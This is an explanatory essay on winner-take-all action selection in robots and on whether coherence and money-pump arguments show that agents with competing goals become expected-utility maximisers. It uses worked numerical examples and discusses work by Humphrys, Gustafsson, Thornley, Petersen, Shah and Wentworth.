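# Does selection turn agents with competing goals into expected-utility maximisers?

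## How winner-take-all agents choose, and what their inconsistency can cost

A winner-take-all agent has several goals, but only one controls its behaviour at any moment. For each goal, the agent has a candidate action and a number called a bid, and it carries out the action with the highest bid. The other goals have no influence on that action, however many there are. The idea comes from ethology, the study of animal behaviour, and roboticists adopted it in the 1980s and 1990s, when they needed machines that could pursue several tasks with one body.

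In decision theory, the ideal agent is an expected-utility maximiser, which scores every outcome on one fixed scale of value and chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average score. A winner-take-all agent can fall short of this ideal by choosing in circles, taking A over B, B over C and C over A, or by passing over a compromise that would be acceptable under each of its goals. A common argument is that such faults put an agent at a disadvantage, so some form of selection will remove them and leave an expected-utility maximiser. Each step of this argument could fail separately, and small numerical examples make it easier to see where.

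### One goal at a time

According to the classical view in ethology, an animal's movements express only one behaviour system at a time. Humphrys, in *Towards self-organising action selection*, connects the term "winner-take-all" with that view. The winning behaviour's action is carried out exactly, without being merged with the actions of other behaviours. The related drives model is older and goes back to the psychologist Clark Hull's work in the 1940s. Each drive has a strength that depends on what the animal senses and on its internal condition, and the strongest drive determines the action.

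The best-known version in robotics is the "subsumption architecture". *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) divides control into layers that all run all the time. The lowest keeps the robot from touching objects, the next makes it wander about, another heads for distant places that look reachable, and higher layers build maps and carry out plans. A higher layer takes over by suppressing a lower layer's output and substituting its own signal. Brooks wanted the robot to cope with goals whose importance changes with the situation. For example, when a robot inspecting railway track hears a train, getting off the track matters more than inspecting the next few ties, though the robot still has to keep its balance while it moves. The design was not entirely winner-take-all, because the module that avoids obstacles adds a repulsive force for each sonar reading to the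 pull of the desired heading, and steers along the sum.

In a layered robot, the designer fixes in advance which layers can suppress which others. The computer scientist Humphrys replaced this fixed order with goals that compete as equals at every step. (He called the goals "agents" and the agent they share a "creature".) A strict priority list is then the special case in which the same goals always outbid the same others. This competition can beat a fixed list, at least in simulation. *Action selection in a hypothetical house robot* reports 13.446 points per hundred steps for learnt bids and 8.612 for a strict hierarchy. *Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles Using a Hierarchical Behavior-Based Arbitration Scheme* (Orzechowski, Burger and Lauer, 2020) later took the same general approach, proposing a layered scheme of competing behaviours because the finite state machines in most automated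 vehicles are hard to explain, maintain and scale.

Everything then depends on where the bids come from. The rule in Humphrys (1997), *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, is that each goal bids what it would lose if another goal acted instead. To know what it would lose, each goal needs values for actions, and reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour by trial and error from numerical rewards, supplies them. For every situation and action the goal learns a number Q, the total reward it can expect if the agent takes that action now, with later rewards counting for less. If goal *i* favours action *a* and the current winner favours action *b*, the bid of goal *i* is

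bid = Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(b).

A goal can have a low bid because little is at stake for it, or because the winner's action suits it nearly as well as its own. Goals that do not share a set of actions have no values for each other's proposals, so they learn their bids by sampling. After each step controlled by another goal, a goal compares the reward it predicted with the reward that followed and moves its bid towards the difference. The winner's bid is not updated. Its loss is zero, so an update would lower its bid until another goal overtook it, and control would keep switching between goals indefinitely.

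This rule ignores how many goals lose, and Humphrys defends that choice. Suppose one goal values an action at 10 and the alternative at 0, while each of six other goals values them at 3 and 5. Adding up the values gives 28 for the action and 30 for the alternative, so the majority wins. Under the bidding rule the lone goal wins, because it stands to lose 10 and each of the others only 2. Humphrys thinks this is usually right, because a gap of 10 probably means that the goal cannot recover if the agent misses this chance, and he expects different goals to face such moments at different times. He also gives a case in which several goals face heavy losses together, and concedes that adding up the values works better there. His defence therefore depends on an empirical guess about how often such emergencies coincide.

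Humphrys compares several versions of the bid. The simplest is the value a goal assigns to its favourite action, regardless of the alternatives. Another is the gap between the values a goal assigns to its best and worst options on the menu. Neither requires knowing which goal is winning. When the menu has two options, the gap equals the learnt bid for any goal that loses out. The worked examples below use this best-to-worst gap.

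### Expected utility and its axioms

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the standard formula. List the possible states of the world S₁ to Sₙ, write Cr(S) for the agent's degree of belief in a state, and write U(O) for the utility of the outcome that an act A produces in that state. The expected utility of the act is

EU(A) = U(O₁)·Cr(S₁) + … + U(Oₙ)·Cr(Sₙ),

and the agent takes the act with the highest total. Utility need not equal money. Schwarz considers someone who prefers £100 for certain to a 20% chance of £1,000, although the gamble is worth £200 on average. If the utilities of £0, £100 and £1,000 are 0, 1 and 4, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 and the certain £100 has 1, so the cautious choice maximises expected utility.

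The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern studied preferences among lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. They showed that an agent's preferences fit this formula for some utility function exactly when those preferences satisfy a short list of axioms. Most presentations have four axioms. Schwarz adds a fifth, Reduction, under which a lottery over lotteries counts the same as a single lottery with the same final probabilities.

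Completeness requires that for any two options the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Independence requires that if the agent finds A at least as good as B, it also finds a lottery that yields A on heads and C on tails at least as good as one that yields B on heads and C on tails, and likewise for any other probabilities. Continuity requires that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it is indifferent between B and some lottery that yields either A or C, which rules out infinite differences in importance.

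By comparison, an agent with a strict priority list breaks only some of these conditions. Suppose a cleaning robot compares its options by the probability of hitting someone, and considers the state of the floor only when those probabilities are equal. Its preferences are complete and transitive, so it never goes in circles, but they violate Continuity, so it doesn't maximise expected utility. The robot would not accept any increase in the probability of a collision, however small, for any improvement in the floor. No gamble between "clean floor" and "collision" can therefore be exactly as good as "dirty floor, no collision".

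### A circle of three options

Take a robot that has to choose a place to shelter. It has three goals (food, warmth and safety) and knows three sites. The goals score the sites like this:

| Site | Food | Warmth | Safety | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

When the robot chooses between A and B, food bids 3 for A, while warmth and safety each bid 2 for B. Food's bid is the highest, so the robot takes A. Between B and C, warmth bids 3 for B, while food and safety each bid 2 for C, so the robot takes B. Between C and A, safety bids 4 for C, while food and warmth each bid 1 for A, so the robot takes C. It therefore chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, which violates Transitivity.

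Such a circle allows a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with what it had minus the fees. In Schwarz's version someone swaps C for B, B for A and A for C, pays a penny each time, and ends up holding C again with three pence less. Suppose each move between sites uses energy worth 0.4 to each of the robot's goals, and the robot starts at C. If it moved to B, warmth would gain 3 − 0.4 = 2.6, while food and safety would each lose 2 + 0.4 = 2.4. Warmth therefore has the highest bid, and the robot moves. The move from B to A has the same figures, with food in the lead. In the move from A to C, safety gains 3.6 and the other two goals lose 1.4 each. After three moves the robot is back at C, and every goal is worse off by 1.2. The rule doesn't stop it there, because the energy already used lowers the scores of all sites equally, so the gaps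 between them, and hence the bids, stay the same. After four circuits each goal has lost 4.8, more than any site was worth to any goal at the start.

The pump has limits that the bare statement "its preferences are circular" hides. At a fee of 0.5 or more the warmth goal no longer outbids the others for the move from C to B, and the circle breaks. The offers also have to come in pairs. If all three sites are open at once, food proposes A with a bid of 3, warmth proposes B with a bid of 3, and safety proposes C with a bid of 4. The robot goes to C and stays there, and moving fees only strengthen the case for staying. (With Humphrys's step-by-step bids, in which a goal bids only against the current leader, the competition also settles on C if A or B is in the lead at the start. If C leads at the start it stops at B, because food's bid and warmth's bid then tie at exactly 3; raise food's score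 for A by any amount less than 1 and every start ends at C.)

However, the pump can work without a clever trader. At each site the robot would accept one of the two possible moves and refuse the other, and the moves it accepts all lead round the circle in the same direction. If the environment offered it one alternative at a time, at random, the robot would complete the circle about once every six offers.

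Schwarz calls an agent "myopic" if it treats each offer as the only decision it will ever face. An agent that knows the whole series of offers can instead reason backwards from the end. At the last offer it would swap A for C, so accepting A at the offer before that means finishing with C and three fees. It prefers B to that, so it stops at B, having paid once. Schwarz shows that a different series of offers still leads such an agent to pay a fee it could have avoided. The agent starts with A and faces three decisions. First, it can pay a fee to keep A for good, or go on. Second, it can take B, or go on. Third, it can take C, or keep A for nothing. It would choose C over A at the third decision, so the second is a choice between B and C, and it would take B. The first is therefore a choice between B and A minus the fee, and the agent pays the fee. Yet it could have kept A for free by declining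 every offer. Paying is a dominated strategy, meaning that some available alternative is never worse and sometimes better according to the agent's own preferences.

Humphrys's design is closer to the myopic agent, since each goal learns the value of an action as if it will choose every action from the next step onwards. The warmth goal's bid for site B therefore does not reflect the food goal's bid for A one step later.

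This inconsistency requires at least three goals. Suppose there are only two, and one scores X above Y by a gap of g while the other scores Y above X by a gap of h. The bidding rule selects X when g is greater than h, which is exactly when X has the higher sum of scores. If the goals agree, the sum agrees with them. So with two goals and two options on offer, the agent behaves as if it were maximising the sum, and its preferences cannot form a cycle. A third goal breaks this equivalence because the rule doesn't add together the gaps of goals that favour the same option. In the choice between A and B, the gaps for warmth and safety total 4 and the gap for food is 3, but the agent compares 3 with 2. If it used the sum, it would always prefer C to B and B to A.

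### A compromise that no goal proposes

The other fault, missing a compromise that would serve both goals better on average, can arise with only two goals. Suppose the robot's goals are food and water, and three places have these (food, water) scores: A is (10, 0), B is (0, 10) and C is (9, 9). When all three are available, the food goal bids 10 for A and the water goal bids 10 for B, so neither bids for C. If ties go to each goal in turn, the robot alternates between A and B and averages (5, 5), when it could have had (9, 9) every time. Each goal loses an average of 4 points per decision, without any trader, fee or trick.

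Always going to C is a Pareto improvement on that alternation, meaning that it makes at least one goal better off and none worse off. A single visit to C is not a Pareto improvement on a single visit to A, which gives food 10, so the loss appears only over a run of choices. An agent that maximised a fixed weighted sum of the goals' scores would choose C unless one goal weighed more than nine times as much as the other, in which case it would always go to the place that scores highest on the more heavily weighted goal. No fixed weights would make it alternate between A and B while C is available.

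The same numbers produce menu dependence, where the choice between two options depends on whether a third is available. Offered only A and C, the robot goes to C, because water bids 9 for it and food bids 1 against it. When B is also available, water proposes B instead. C is then no longer proposed, although nothing about A or C has changed.

This happens because each goal submits only its first choice, as Humphrys says of the competing parts of his system. He also describes a variant that considers every action and takes the one whose worst-hit goal loses least. In the example that is C, where neither goal loses more than 1. The variant needs a set of actions that all the goals can evaluate, and Humphrys warns that compromise should be possible but not automatic, because an agent that always compromises may never finish anything. *A fine-grained alternative to the subsumption architecture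 for mobile robot control* (Rosenblatt and Payton, 1989) had already traced basic limits of layered control to a similar difficulty, which is that the rest of the system cannot access the information inside each behaviour. In Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation*, behaviours send votes for and against actions to a central arbiter, which combines them. An arbiter that added up the scores in the example would choose C, but the system would no longer be winner-take-all.

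An agent can also lose without an exploiter, by switching goals too often. Humphrys discusses an example from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, in which a hungry and thirsty animal has food to the north and water to the south. It walks north and eats a little, but then thirst becomes more urgent and it leaves for the south before it is full, arriving there starving. A winner-take-all agent can avoid this if its bids reflect distance as well as need. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number between 0 and 1. If water is one step away, the thirst goal gets 1 by acting now and γ by waiting a step, so it bids 1 − γ. If water is two steps away, it gets γ or γ², so it bids only γ(1 − γ). Because the thirst goal bids less when water is far away, an animal beside food tends to keep eating until it has nearly finished. How much a winner-take-all agent loses therefore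 depends heavily on how its bids are calculated, as well as on the rule that the highest bid wins.

### Hunger and other changes of state

An agent can reverse its choice without being inconsistent. Humphrys describes a creature with a feeding goal and a cleaning goal. The feeding goal bids more the hungrier the creature is, the cleaning goal bids more the dirtier it is, and a very dirty creature cleans itself only once it is no longer hungry. For each combination of hunger and dirt, the creature makes the same choice every time, and a single utility function over options and internal states can represent the whole pattern. An observer who ignored hunger would record only that the creature prefers food to cleaning in the morning and cleaning to food at noon. Biologists studying living animals have also had to distinguish such changes of state from real inconsistency.

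The sheltering robot's scores and needs, by contrast, stay fixed throughout the cycle, and only the pair of sites on offer changes. A fair test for inconsistency therefore holds the agent's state constant and varies the options.

That test requires care about what counts as part of an option. Schwarz advises that when an agent seems to violate expected utility, we should first check whether the outcomes are described in a way that includes everything that matters to the agent. In one of his cases, from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children, and she would rather toss a coin for the treat than give it to either child outright. No utilities for "Abbie gets the treat" and "Ben gets the treat" fit her preference. Her preference does fit once the outcomes include whether the procedure was fair, and most people would accept this new description because a mother can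 care about fairness. Redescribing the outcomes also removes the circle in the robot's choices if "B, when the alternative was C" counts as a different outcome from "B, when the alternative was A", but the robot still loses 1.2 per round. "Coherent" is therefore useful only relative to a stated set of outcomes, where it means that one utility function over those outcomes can represent the agent's choices.

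### From inconsistency to selection

Arguments about winner-take-all agents often treat four separate claims as one: that the agent is inconsistent, that somebody could exploit it, that exploitation harms it in the environment where it operates, and that selection removes the inconsistency.

The sheltering robot is inconsistent on any reading of Transitivity, but it can be exploited only if the offers come in pairs, the fees stay below 0.5, and the robot either ignores later offers when it chooses or faces a series designed to exploit an agent that foresees them. If its surroundings always present the full menu, the robot never acts on its disposition to choose in a circle between pairs.

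The harm from inconsistency also depends on the environment. Choosing in a circle hardly matters if it happens once in a lifetime and the fee is trivial, whereas an agent that misses the compromise between food and water loses 4 on each goal at every decision, even if nobody exploits it. Missing compromises is therefore more likely to cause a serious loss, although money pumps get more attention. In *Hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection*, Joanna Bryson compared two control architectures in a simulated world built by Toby Tyrrell. She argues that an agent can ignore large parts of its surroundings in pursuit of its more important goals and still be very successful in a complex, changing and hostile environment. Ignoring information is different from choosing in circles, so her result does not show that circles do little harm, but it is evidence against assuming that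 any failure to use all available information must do serious harm.

Even a harmful fault may persist if no better variant is available, or if the machinery needed to fix it would be a greater burden than the fault itself. Selection could also remove circles in more than one way. Doubling every score of the safety goal in the sheltering example removes the circle, because B then beats A, and C beats both. The robot still lets the highest bid decide, and its choices among those three sites now fit a single utility function, but new sites with other scores could bring a circle back. A fixed priority list would also end the circles, as would a habit of refusing all trades. To show that selection produces expected-utility maximisers, one would have to show both that it selects against circles and that it favours expected-utility maximisation over fixes that need less machinery.

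Such a change could happen in four ways. Training adjusts the agent's internal parameters towards whatever earned more reward, so it can correct only faults that reduce reward in the situations it covers. Under competition, each agent stays the same, but rivals that choose differently can take its resources or replace it. With self-modification, the agent rewrites its own decision rule because it expects to do better under a new one, which raises the question of which goal controls that decision. Through reflection, the agent recognises that its choices go in circles, concludes that this is a mistake by its own standards, and changes its preferences.

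## What the coherence theorems prove about such agents

AI safety researchers use a general form of the argument from inconsistency to expected utility, called the coherence argument. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version in a 2007 paper on self-improving AI, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later made it well known. The first premise is that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. The second is that sufficiently advanced agents will not follow dominated strategies. The conclusion is that such agents will choose as expected-utility maximisers do.

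*Coherence theorems*, an article on the mathematical explainer website Arbital, quotes Omohundro's example of someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and who will therefore waste a lot of money on taxis. The article generalises from such cases that if no consistent ordering fits an agent's behaviour, the agent must be following dominated strategies. Yudkowsky adds that many different theorems single out expected utility, and that no rival theory of choice has comparable support. The first premise is a mathematical claim, so one can check it against the theorems.

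### Axioms and representations

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms: Completeness, Transitivity, Independence and Continuity. The theorem does not involve trades or losses, so it gives an agent no reason to satisfy the axioms. The statistician Leonard Savage proved a more ambitious version that derives both the agent's degrees of belief and its utilities from its preferences, instead of taking probabilities as given. His theorem also assumes axioms about preference and shows that preferences satisfying them can be represented as maximising expected utility.

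The "Dutch book" theorems do mention losses. According to them, an agent will accept a set of bets that guarantees a net loss if its degrees of belief break the laws of probability. These theorems constrain the agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest to the first premise. According to this theorem, a policy (a rule that fixes an action for each possible observation) is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a nonzero probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it does not apply to an agent with circular preferences.

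The philosopher Elliott Thornley went through this list in 2023 and concluded that no coherence theorem of the kind claimed exists. Omohundro had tried to derive expected utility from avoiding losses alone, but in Thornley's view he overlooked both Completeness and Continuity, and treated any ranking without cycles as complete.

The sheltering robot from the previous section breaks only one of the four axioms, if each of its goals values a lottery at its average score. For two options X and Y, let dᵢ be the amount by which goal *i* scores X above Y. The highest bid belongs to a goal that favours X exactly when

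max dᵢ + min dᵢ > 0.

This sum is always positive, negative or zero, and when it is zero any small bonus that all the goals share will break the tie, so the robot's preferences are complete. Independence holds because mixing X and Y with the same third option, in the same proportions, multiplies every gap by the same number and so doesn't change which one the robot prefers. Continuity holds because the gaps vary smoothly with the probabilities. Only Transitivity fails, so if a change made the robot transitive over all lotteries without affecting the other three properties, the robot would be an expected-utility maximiser by the theorem.

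Such a change has to cover a lot of ground, however. Doubling the safety scores removed the circle among the three sites, but not among gambles over the same sites. Let L be a gamble with a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of C, and let M have these chances the other way round. With the doubled safety scores, the averages are:

| Option | Food | Warmth | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 3 | 4 |
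| L | 2.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| M | 2.33 | 0.33 | 5.33 |

The robot takes L over B because food bids 2.67 against warmth's 2.33. It takes M over L because safety bids 2.67 against the other goals' 0.33. It takes B over M because warmth bids 2.67 against food's 2.33.

### A money pump for each axiom

The theorems give no reason to satisfy the axioms, so defenders of the axioms have looked for one in money pumps. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, asks, for each axiom, whether an agent that breaks it would knowingly pay for something it could have kept for free. The agent must know the whole series of offers in advance, because losing to a better-informed trader need not be a sign of irrationality. He holds that rational preferences must not lead to such a loss in any possible situation, however unlikely, since an agent's rationality should not depend on luck.

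Gustafsson begins with cyclic preferences. He and Schwarz both show that foresight protects an agent from the usual money pump but not from what Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump, a series of three decisions that starts with an offer to pay a fee and keep A for good.

An agent that predicts its own later choices may have no reason, after making an irrational choice, to expect that it will choose rationally from then on. In the Upfront Money Pump, the agent pays at the first decision and the series ends there, so the argument does not depend on the agent trusting itself after a mistake. Gustafsson extends the series with earlier and larger payments until the agent pays over $1,000,000 for what it already had. The same construction works for cycles of any length.

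Completeness needs a different money pump. An agent with incomplete preferences has what philosophers call a preferential gap between some options, which differs from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and an orange will choose the apple if a small coin comes with it, but someone with a gap between them may still have no preference. If an agent has a gap between A and B, and also between B and A− (A minus a small fee), it could trade A for B and then B for A−. But its preferences don't force it to make either trade, and it might stop after trading A for B.

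Gustafsson argues that a rational agent would refuse the first of these trades, because trading could lead to something worse than A and could not lead to anything it prefers to A. He then turns this caution against the agent in four decisions:

1. Take A−, or go on.
2. Take A with a double fee, or go on.
3. Take B, or go on.
4. Take B with a fee, or keep A for nothing.

The agent might choose either option at the fourth decision, so at the third it takes B rather than risk paying a fee for B. At the second, it might therefore choose A with the double fee or go on to B. At the first, it takes A− to avoid risking the double fee, although it could have kept A by refusing everything.

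A person violates independence if they prefer $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Suppose this person holds a ticket that has a two-in-three chance of surviving a first stage and then a one-in-two chance of winning $3 million, which makes a one-in-three chance overall. A trader will offer a certain $1 million for the ticket if it survives. The holder foresees accepting, which would turn the ticket into a two-in-three chance of $1 million, and so pays a small fee before the first stage to stop the trader from making the offer. The holder could have kept the original gamble for free by refusing the offer later.

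Gustafsson finds only what he calls almost a money-pump argument for Continuity. Someone who would not accept any risk of sudden death, however small, for a second candy bar would pay a fixed amount to remove that risk even as it shrinks towards zero, but they would get the risk removed in return. He acknowledges that some preferences violate only Continuity and never lead to a certain loss. The cleaning robot with a strict priority list also violates only Continuity, so the pressure on it to maximise expected utility is weaker.

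The arguments also depend on one another:

| Axiom | Other axioms the argument assumes | What the pump extracts | Sheltering robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cycles | None | A certain loss | Breaks it |
| Completeness | None | A certain loss | Satisfies it |
| Transitivity | Completeness | A certain loss | Breaks it |
| Independence | Completeness, Transitivity | A certain loss | Satisfies it |
| Continuity | Completeness, Transitivity, Independence | A fixed payment for a tiny change in risk | Satisfies it |

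The sheltering robot is therefore exposed to the argument that needs the fewest assumptions.

### Sticking to a plan

An agent could also escape a pump by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and keeping to that decision. Philosophers call this resolute choice. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of it and rejects them all as answers to money-pump arguments.

In the simplest version, the agent follows its plan even when it would now prefer not to. He objects that an agent's preferences already cover everything it cares about, so choosing against them is irrational. In another version, adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences. The agent then keeps its money, but he thinks this supports his argument, because the agent had to give up its original preferences to avoid the loss. An agent might instead make itself unable to deviate, as Odysseus did by having his crew tie him to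 the mast. The original problem did not include that option, and the trader can charge for it.

In some of the remaining versions, the agent cares about keeping to plans, or about not being pumped, for its own sake. Gustafsson replies that by the time of the last offer, the agent has already lost the chance to keep the original item for free, and caring about that is like caring about any other sunk cost. In the mildest version, the agent keeps to its plan only as long as it does not prefer to deviate. This would not stop pumps that exploit cyclic preferences, because there the agent does prefer to deviate. It would block the pump for Completeness if rationality required agents to keep to their plans in this way. Gustafsson sees no reason why rationality would require this, since dropping a plan does not seem irrational when the agent does not prefer it to the alternative.

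All of these replies concern what is rational, while the question about selection concerns what an agent ends up with, and an agent that irrationally keeps to its plan still keeps its money. The philosopher Arif Ahmed pointed out that agents with cyclic preferences could regulate their own choices and so avoid exploitation. Gustafsson answered that this was irrelevant to whether cyclic preferences are irrational, and he says that his argument does not aim to show that acyclic preferences are useful. Ahmed's point is relevant, however, to a process that rewards agents by results.

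### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Thornley's main objection concerns Completeness. If an agent's preferences are incomplete, no utility function represents them, and the arguments for full Transitivity, Independence and Continuity don't apply to it either. The coherence argument therefore needs a reason to expect complete preferences. A money pump for Completeness provides one only if the agent ignores what it turned down earlier. Thornley proposes a simple rule for an agent that takes those earlier options into account, which is never to choose an option it strictly disprefers to one it previously turned down.

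An agent with a gap between A and B can then trade A for B but will refuse to trade B for A−, because it already turned down A. If it refuses the first three offers in the series of four decisions, it cannot accept B with a fee at the last, because it already turned down B without one, so it ends up with A without paying anything.

Thornley also argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can predict its own choices. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule would make it act against its preferences if it prefers X to Y, so that the rule forbids Y, but also prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, it then prefers X to Z as well. Both options are therefore worse than X, and an agent with foresight would have taken X.

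The rule resembles the mild version of resolute choice that Gustafsson rejects. But to block the prediction that advanced agents will have complete preferences, Thornley only has to show that agents with incomplete preferences could follow the rule and would have good reason to, not that rationality requires them to.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, developed a formal version called "Dynamic Strong Maximality". The agent compares whole plans rather than single options. It sets aside the plans that its preferences rule out now, then picks any remaining plan that no other remaining plan strictly dominated at an earlier point. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The proof also covers uncertainty, including cases where the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards, provided that the agent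 reasons backwards from the end.

An agent that remembers which options it has refused might gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this "trammelling" and argues that it does not happen when the agent knows the structure of its choices. His example is a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will stop, but its choice of direction was still arbitrary. Some trammelling can occur when unforeseen options appear, but Petersen proves that if the agent can compare options only within separate classes, it still chooses arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are classes.

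A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, apparently the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, objected that the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so the rule merely completes the preferences at once instead of gradually. Petersen replied that an agent repeatedly offered A, an improved A and B may take B today and the improved A tomorrow, so its first choice did not reveal a strict preference for B. They were partly describing different things, one a single run of behaviour and the other everything the agent might have done. Wentworth had once held that incomplete preferences need not involve any dominated strategy, but he withdrew this claim in *Why Not Subagents?*, where the argument depends on whether subagents with different goals would strike deals with one another.

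None of this directly protects a winner-take-all agent, which has no gaps in its preferences and whose fault is circular or menu-dependent choice. Thornley's argument that his rule is painless assumes that strict preferences are transitive. Petersen assumes "strong acyclicity", which rules out any cycle of preferences that includes a strict one. The sheltering robot violates both assumptions because its preferences form a circle and are all strict.

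### Looser definitions and a toy theorem

Rohin Shah, another AI alignment researcher, replied to Thornley that coherence theorems do exist under a less strict definition. Every theorem has assumptions, and a summary in ordinary English will leave some of them out. As an example, he proved a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every switch from one possible world to another, and no series of switches back to the start costs it money overall. If it would pay to switch from world A to world B, and from B to C, then it would switch from C back to A only if someone paid it.

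The sheltering robot fails this test. It would give up almost 0.5 units of energy to move from C to B, almost 0.5 to move from B to A, and almost 1.5 to move from A to C, so a trader who set the fees accordingly could take nearly 2.5 units per circuit. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it only rules out cycles, which is far less than showing that an agent maximises expected utility. He and Shah agreed about the mathematics but disagreed over whether earlier writers had made a real error or had only summarised loosely. Shah's modest theorem is the relevant one for winner-take-all agents.

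Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, reach a stronger conclusion in a narrower setting. An agent moves through a series of states up to a fixed final time. Its current state and action determine the next state, and only the final state has any value. They prove that some policies are optimal only if all final states are equally good. Their simplest example is an agent that could reach any state at every step but always stays where it is. Staying is optimal from every starting state only if no state is better than another.

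A circling robot gives a similar result. At each step it can stay at its site or move from A to C, C to B or B to A, and it always moves. For the last move before nightfall to be optimal from every site, C must be at least as good as A, B at least as good as C, and A at least as good as B, so all three sites must be equally good. The argument needs no trader or fee, and Wentworth and Lorell use this feature of their theorem against the objection that nobody in real life will run a money pump.

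They acknowledge that the setting contains no uncertainty, so the theorem yields values but no probabilities, and that uncertainty about the current state would completely destroy the proof. The agent also has no memory beyond the state. Thornley's rule requires the agent to remember what it turned down, so the theorem does not cover an agent that follows the rule unless the state records those refusals.

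### Thornley's rule and the sheltering robot

Thornley designed his rule for agents with gaps, but we can also apply it to the robot that chooses in circles. The robot starts at A and spends 0.4 units of energy to move to C. It can then move to B, and warmth's bid is still the highest. Under the rule, the robot refuses because it turned down A earlier and prefers A to B. It stays at C and keeps the rest of its energy. The pump stops after one move, though the robot has not adopted a utility function. Its goals and bids are unchanged, and its preferences between pairs of sites still form a circle.

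The rule also works against the Upfront Money Pump, which exploits agents with foresight. If the robot declines to pay a fee to keep A, it cannot then take B, because it has just turned down A minus the fee, which it prefers to B. At the last decision it cannot take C, because it has turned down B, which it prefers to C. It therefore keeps A, and because it foresees this from the start, it pays nothing.

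This is an illustration, and a general proof would run into difficulties. At C the robot prefers to move to B, and at the end of the upfront series it prefers C to A. In both cases the rule makes it act against its preferences, which the rule never requires of an agent with transitive preferences. Gustafsson would call these choices irrational. The rule can also leave the robot with no permitted choice. After refusing B, it has turned down an option it prefers to C. If a third offer arrives, staying at C breaks the rule, and so does going back to A with two fees paid. The obvious fix is to apply the rule only to moves and always permit staying.

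Where the robot stops depends on where it starts. From A it stops at C, which has the highest total score, but from C it stops at B, and from B it stops at A. The robot is also protected only as long as it remembers its refusals. If it forgot them every night, a trader could lead it round the circle one step per day.

Menu dependence allows a different kind of exploitation. In the food-and-water example, with A at (10, 0), B at (0, 10) and C at (9, 9), suppose the robot picks A and a trader then offers C for a fee of 3. Water bids 6 for the trade and food bids 4 against it, so the robot pays and ends with (6, 6), although it could have chosen (9, 9) for free at the start. Foresight is a complete defence in this case. If the robot knows that the offer will follow either first choice, then A and B both lead to (6, 6), so both goals propose C from the start. Without the trader, the robot goes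 back to alternating between A and B, and a rule against accepting bad trades does not prevent the resulting loss.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Shah's 2018 essay *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* had already raised a more basic problem. If a utility function may range over whole histories of the world, then any behaviour maximises one, namely the function that assigns 1 to every history in which the agent does what it actually does and 0 to all others. By this standard, the circling robot and a rock are both perfect maximisers. An expected-utility maximiser in this sense need not pursue anything, so Shah concluded that anyone predicting dangerous AI must argue separately that the AI will have goals.

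Wentworth and Lorell agree that if one may choose rewards freely at every step, any policy is optimal for some rewards, but they argue that coherence rules out behaviour only relative to a restricted set of outcomes. They compare this to electric fields. For any field, some arrangement of charges would produce it, but only certain fields are possible in a vacuum, away from the charges. Similarly, coherence constrains an agent's behaviour when the agent acts for outcomes far in the future and values nothing along the way for its own sake. The discussion of *Coherence of Caches and Agents* similarly considers only long-term utility, and under this restriction an agent's values are no longer arbitrary.

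Gustafsson restricts outcomes differently, treating two as the same if rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. This prevents an agent from excusing every circle by describing its options more finely. His test depends on a judgement about what an agent may reasonably care about, while Wentworth and Lorell's depends on when the things the agent values occur.

A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* accepted that restricting outcomes makes the claim stronger, but asked why we should expect an advanced AI to care only about those outcomes. The commenter also objected that an agent that can be represented as a utility maximiser does not necessarily work like one internally. Both points apply to winner-take-all agents, since a robot whose scores happened to produce no circular preferences would fit a utility function even while its goals competed for control at every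 step.

A natural restriction for the sheltering robot is to let utility depend only on the site where it spends the night and the energy it has left, with more energy always better. No utility function of this kind can represent a robot that goes round the circle, because staying put would leave it at the same site with more energy. The robot that follows Thornley's rule can't be represented this way either. Depending on where it starts, it spends energy to move from A to C, from C to B, or from B to A. C with less energy would then have to be at least as good as A, which is better than A with less energy, which is at least as good as B, which is better than B with less energy, which is at least as good as C. This would make C better with less energy, which contradicts the assumption that more energy is always better. Yet on any single night, this robot moves only once, as long as it remembers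 its refusals.

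## Whether competing goals would agree to merge into one utility function

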